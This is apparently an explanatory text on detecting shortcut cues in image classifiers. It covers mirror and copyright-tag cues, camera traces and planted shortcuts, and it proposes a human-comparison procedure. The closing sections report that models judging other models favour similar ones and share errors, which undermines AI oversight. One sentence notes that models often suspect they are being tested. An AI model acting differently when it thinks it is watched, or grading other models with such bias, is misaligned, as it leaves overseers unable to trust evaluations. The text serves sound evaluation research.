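A tester can check whether a model uses the picture it is given by changing the picture and keeping the question the same. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 624 pairs of pictures, each with one multiple-choice question. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other is similar but has a misleading cue, such as a mirror reflection, a partly hidden object, or a picture of an object in place of the real thing. Such cues also occur outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues describe a vehicle that braked in an emergency because its vision system mistook the images on a billboard for things on the road.

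Their score is the share of a model's accuracy that the misleading cue removes:

sensitivity = |normal accuracy − misleading accuracy| ÷ normal accuracy

In the mirror category, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86.5% of the normal pictures right and 54.8% of the misleading ones. Its accuracy fell by 31.7 percentage points, so its sensitivity was 31.7 ÷ 86.5, or 37%.

| | Accuracy on misleading pictures | Sensitivity |
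|---|---|---|
| People | 98.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 63.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 58.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 42.1% |

All 18 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The researchers also lowered the scores somewhat by dropping some of the pairs that two small models got right in both versions. That can't explain the whole gap between the models and people, who found nearly all the remaining pictures easy.

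Sensitivity should be interpreted alongside accuracy. A model whose accuracy fell from 40% to 36% would have a sensitivity of 10%, better than any model in the study, even though it was usually wrong on both kinds of picture.

The pairs also showed that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. One misleading picture showed two overlapping books and a receipt, and the question asked how many books there were. Qwen2.5-VL 7B correctly answered two, but it also answered two for the normal picture, which had only one book. When the researchers covered the receipt in the misleading picture, the answer changed. The model had apparently counted the overlapping books as one and the receipt as the other. In about 4% of cases, models were right on the misleading picture and wrong on the normal one. These correct answers raise the accuracy on misleading pictures, which makes a model look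 less sensitive than it is.

A stricter rule gives credit only when a model is right about every member of a set. In PragMatch, each picture has a sarcastic caption, a literal one, and a mismatched one that fits a different picture. LLaVA-v1.6 7B was right about 74.2% of the sarcastic and mismatched captions when each was scored separately, but it got all three captions right for only 19.0% of the pictures. Guessing would get all three right for 12.5%. Models that give the same answer regardless of the input also do badly under the stricter rule. Three of the four models nearly always answered "not sarcastic", so they were right about at least 96% of the mismatched captions and at most 14% of the sarcastic ones.

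### When a different cue is a fault

A large gap shows that a model uses the rival cue. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, call an image property "confounding" if a person would clearly rule it out. This definition works for a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. But it would also count a real sign of disease as confounding if doctors had wrongly dismissed it, and it would miss a bad cue that seems sensible.

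A better criterion is whether the cue will still predict the answer where people use the model. For the bird models, this depends on q, the share of images in use on which bird and background conflict. The background-only model is wrong on a share q of the images and the bird-only model on 5%, so the background is the better guide only while q is below 5%. The model that uses the background only for unclear birds is wrong on a share 0.2q, so it beats the bird-only model until q reaches 25%. It can therefore work well in ordinary conditions but badly in a wildlife survey that includes many ducks on land.

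By this criterion, the pneumonia network was wrong to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from, since a new hospital has its own machines and its own rate of disease. Keeping the network at one hospital doesn't fully solve the problem. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones every time, and that pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, so a network that used this difference to predict pneumonia could become less accurate if the hospital bought new machines.

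A cue can also go with the answer everywhere and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A network that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital in a study, yet miss untreated patients in the emergency department, because doctors insert the tube after making the diagnosis that the network is supposed to make. A tester should therefore check whether the cue will be present when someone needs the answer.

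Averages also don't show who the mistakes harm. A skin model that relied on coloured patches might make very few errors, but each would be a cancer classified as harmless. If one kind of error is much more serious than the others, even a small performance gap on the images where it occurs can be unacceptable.

Colour and texture in medical images are harder to judge. The networks that Burgert and colleagues tested relied on colour in most medical collections and on texture in some, but this doesn't show that their method is better than doctors'. Colour in a stained tissue sample can be real evidence about the cells, but it can also reflect how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. To separate these effects, a tester could vary the laboratory's typical shade independently of the disease, as Zech and colleagues varied the hospital. If the network stays accurate, including on slides from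 new laboratories, and detects cases that doctors miss, its unusual use of colour is an advantage.

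## Looking for shortcuts nobody has named

The researchers who built Waterbirds already suspected the background, and Zech and colleagues already suspected the hospital. A comparison of mistakes could raise an alarm earlier, because calculating κ doesn't require a suspected cue. The methods described so far suggest a procedure with three steps:

1. Show people and the model the same pictures, hard enough that both are right about 75% of the time. Calculate κ between the model and people, and between pairs of people. If the model's κ is well below the human ceiling, the model is probably doing something that people aren't.
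2. Sort the pictures by who got them right, and look for what the pictures that divide people from the model have in common.
3. Treat that property as the rival cue in a controlled test, which varies it independently of the intended cue.

This is only a proposal. Researchers have tried versions of each step, but nobody seems to have run all three on the same model, so we don't know how often the procedure would find a real shortcut or raise a false alarm.

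### Sorting the pictures

| | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | The picture is easy for everyone | The model may use a cue that people don't |
| Model wrong | The model's cue may be missing or misleading | The picture is hard for everyone, or its label is wrong |

The pictures that only the model gets right are the best place to look for right answers reached for unintended reasons, but many of them will be there by chance. If a person and a model are each right on 75% of 1,000 pictures, with a κ of 0.15, the model will be right and the person wrong on about 159. If two people have the same accuracy and a κ of 0.45, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 103, even though both are human. A tester therefore needs several people's answers to each picture, to keep only the pictures that nearly everyone got wrong.

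*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sorts pictures in a similar way, using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small test photographs, each labeled by about 51 people. Some pictures were easy for people and similar to many training pictures, yet the network's prediction settled only in its later layers. Some of these had text or cluttered backgrounds, and a controlled test could check whether those features affect the network's predictions.

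Sorting pictures by people's mistakes can also create a false difference between models and people. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) reports that almost all CNNs, even a very small one, beat people on the pictures people found hardest. But the researchers chose those pictures because people got them wrong, so even a model no better than people overall would tend to look better on them. To avoid this, one group of people should sort the pictures and another should provide the human scores.

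Very easy and very hard pictures can hide differences between observers. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 very different models, including CLIP and BagNet-33, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the pictures, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. When the researchers removed these pictures, κ between models fell sharply, in many cases almost to 0. Some of that fall is automatic, because they removed pictures on which the models agreed, but with this many models the effect should be small.

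Meding and colleagues also showed people pairs of pictures, each with one that CNNs always got right and one that CNNs always got wrong. People picked the one that was easier for CNNs 81.4% of the time, so the reason a picture is hard for a CNN is often visible. The pairs that people misjudged might be a good place to look for unexpected cues.

### The tag in the corner

Another way to find an unsuspected cue is to compare a model's importance maps, which show the parts of each picture that most influence its output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named their study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. They compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes.

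The two models were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older classifier. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.) But their maps showed that the network used the horse and rider, while the older classifier often used the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag there, and nobody had noticed these tags for almost a decade.

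In a controlled test, the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their program makes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones. A person then looks only at the groups that stand clearly apart. For horses, the older classifier's maps fell into four groups:

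- a horse and rider
- a tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other things found at riding events
- a tag in a wide picture

The program also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network needs square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the borders by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures these borders were mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its answers. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye.

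This study comes close to the second and third steps of the proposed procedure, although it compared two models instead of a model and people. The grouping probably works best for cues that stay in one place, like a tag or a border. A model relying on a cue that moves with the object, such as its surface texture, would produce maps much like those of a model relying on the object's shape.

### Asking people what a network responds to

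Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had people label the patterns that a network responds to. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's choice of that class:

contribution = unit's average response to pictures given that class × weight of the unit for that class

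This gave 1,160 pairs of unit and class. For each pair, five online workers saw the five pictures that produced the strongest response, with the important regions highlighted, and versions of those pictures that exaggerated the pattern the unit responded to. The workers decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A pattern counted as "core" if most workers placed it on the main object and as "spurious" if most placed it elsewhere.

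The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 patterns spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five patterns were spurious. These shares may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers chose the classes that several models found easiest and hardest.

They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding a little noise to either the core or the spurious regions of the pictures. Without noise, it correctly named 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6. Overall, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

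An earlier method looked for units whose responses correlated with a model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that this misses shortcuts that lead to correct answers. If a network correctly names every drake because of the water, there are no mistakes to examine. Their method avoids this problem by starting from the network's answers, right or wrong, but may miss cues that have no specific location in the image.

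*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) used a similar approach. People looked at pictures from two unrelated classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, that strongly activated the same unit. They described any pattern the pictures shared and said whether it looked like a spurious correlation.

### Which camera took the picture

People can't label a cue they can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision encoders, including CLIP. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph, hiding almost all of its subject, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's numbers. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right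 more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on images with text, and more than 30% for some.

They also tested whether these traces affect which images an encoder treats as similar. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Encoders had to match each photograph with the one of the same subject from the other kind of camera. One encoder did this almost perfectly when the wrong options also came from the other kind of camera, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same kind of camera as the photograph it had to match.

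*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) traced this sensitivity to the training data. Photographers use different equipment and settings for different subjects. In LAION, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera traces therefore provide some weak evidence about what a picture shows, and training rewards a network for using them.

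To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training pictures using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each class its own combination and varied the share of the class's pictures that received it. The more closely compression correlated with class, the more a ResNet-50 relied on it. When the correlation was strong, the network's accuracy fell on ordinary pictures but rose on test pictures compressed in the same way. A test set from the same source as the training pictures would therefore have made the shortcut look like an improvement. The network also became more sensitive to traces left by resizing and by the camera, which the researchers hadn't changed.

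Training with blurred, grey and recoloured pictures greatly reduced sensitivity to camera traces. It also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, though such training changes much more than a network's use of these traces.

The researchers found this cue because they thought to check for it, not because a model's mistakes suggested it. Someone following the proposed procedure could also check for it by sorting pictures by camera and compression settings as well as by visible contents.

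### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The methods above have found real shortcuts, but those successes don't show how many shortcuts the methods miss. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of each training set.

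They checked that the models had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to new pictures:

shortcut score = pictures that switch to the planted class when the cue is added ÷ all pictures tested

The test used only pictures the model had not already put in that class. The researchers counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every planted cue. They then tried three kinds of explanation: importance maps, scores for how much an answer depends on a concept the user specifies, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer.

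When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps did highlight the tag, but the maps of sound models often highlighted it too. On tagged hand X-rays, the sound models' maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. Someone looking at such a map could easily mistake a sound model for one that relied on the tag. None of the map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

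The evidence about unknown cues is less clear than the paper suggests. The researchers compared maps from sound and faulty models on pictures without the cue, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. The similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four map methods, so the maps did differ. However, maps from two sound models trained separately might differ as much, and a user normally has only one model to examine.

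In the more direct study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
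| Importance map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, maps and concept scores made people slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and concept scores. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures the usefulness of explanations differently and reports more favorable results for some of them.

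These results don't contradict the discovery of the copyright tag. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test grouping, which covers a whole collection and so includes the pictures that contain the cue. Even with grouping, a map only gives reason to suspect that a model uses a cue. Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a picture of a car showed much more clearly that the classifier relied on it.

### What a comparison with people would miss

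The proposed procedure wouldn't flag a shortcut that people and the model share. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. If people and a model both label a distant bird over a lake as a duck, they will both mislabel a distant crow there, which raises κ. A controlled test could still expose the shortcut, but only if the tester didn't dismiss the model's errors because people made them too.

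Cues that people can't see, such as compression traces, might lower κ by changing which pictures a model gets wrong, but looking through those pictures wouldn't show why.

κ is also useless for a model that makes no mistakes, and by late 2026 the strongest models make few on ordinary photographs. Distorting the pictures produces more mistakes, but it also changes which cues are available. A model might use compression traces on clean photographs and something else when noise covers those traces, so a test with noisy pictures would miss the shortcut. Recent language-capable models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their answers to obviously artificial pictures may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

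### When models share their mistakes

Comparing a model with another model is cheaper than recruiting people, but it works only if the two make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this for language models with CAPA, which extends κ in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. It has the same form as κ:

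CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, this is:

p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …

where p₁(A) is the probability that the first model gives to option A. The measure averages this over all the questions. For questions with n options each, chance agreement is:

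chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) ÷ (n − 1)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Dividing by n − 1 assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with complete certainty. Both get the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong, so κ is 1. If they also choose the same wrong options, CAPA is 1. If they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.60 and chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 ÷ 3, or 0.413, so CAPA is 0.32.

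The researchers calculated CAPA for 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

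This matters when one model checks another's work. In the CAPA study, nine models judged whether other models' answers were right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because the models most similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

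Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

The errors of the most accurate judges were even more strongly correlated, including across companies. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors too. Shared training is one possible reason, but the study couldn't separate it from others, such as unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

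These studies used text, but image models share mistakes too. Suppose an image model and its checker are each wrong on 10% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would be right on 90% of the pictures the first model got wrong. With a κ of 0.7, which is about what Meding and colleagues found between CNNs trained on ImageNet, the checker would be right on only 27% of them. The tester can't tell from the two models' answers alone how many mistakes the checker misses, so they need a set of pictures whose correct answers are known.
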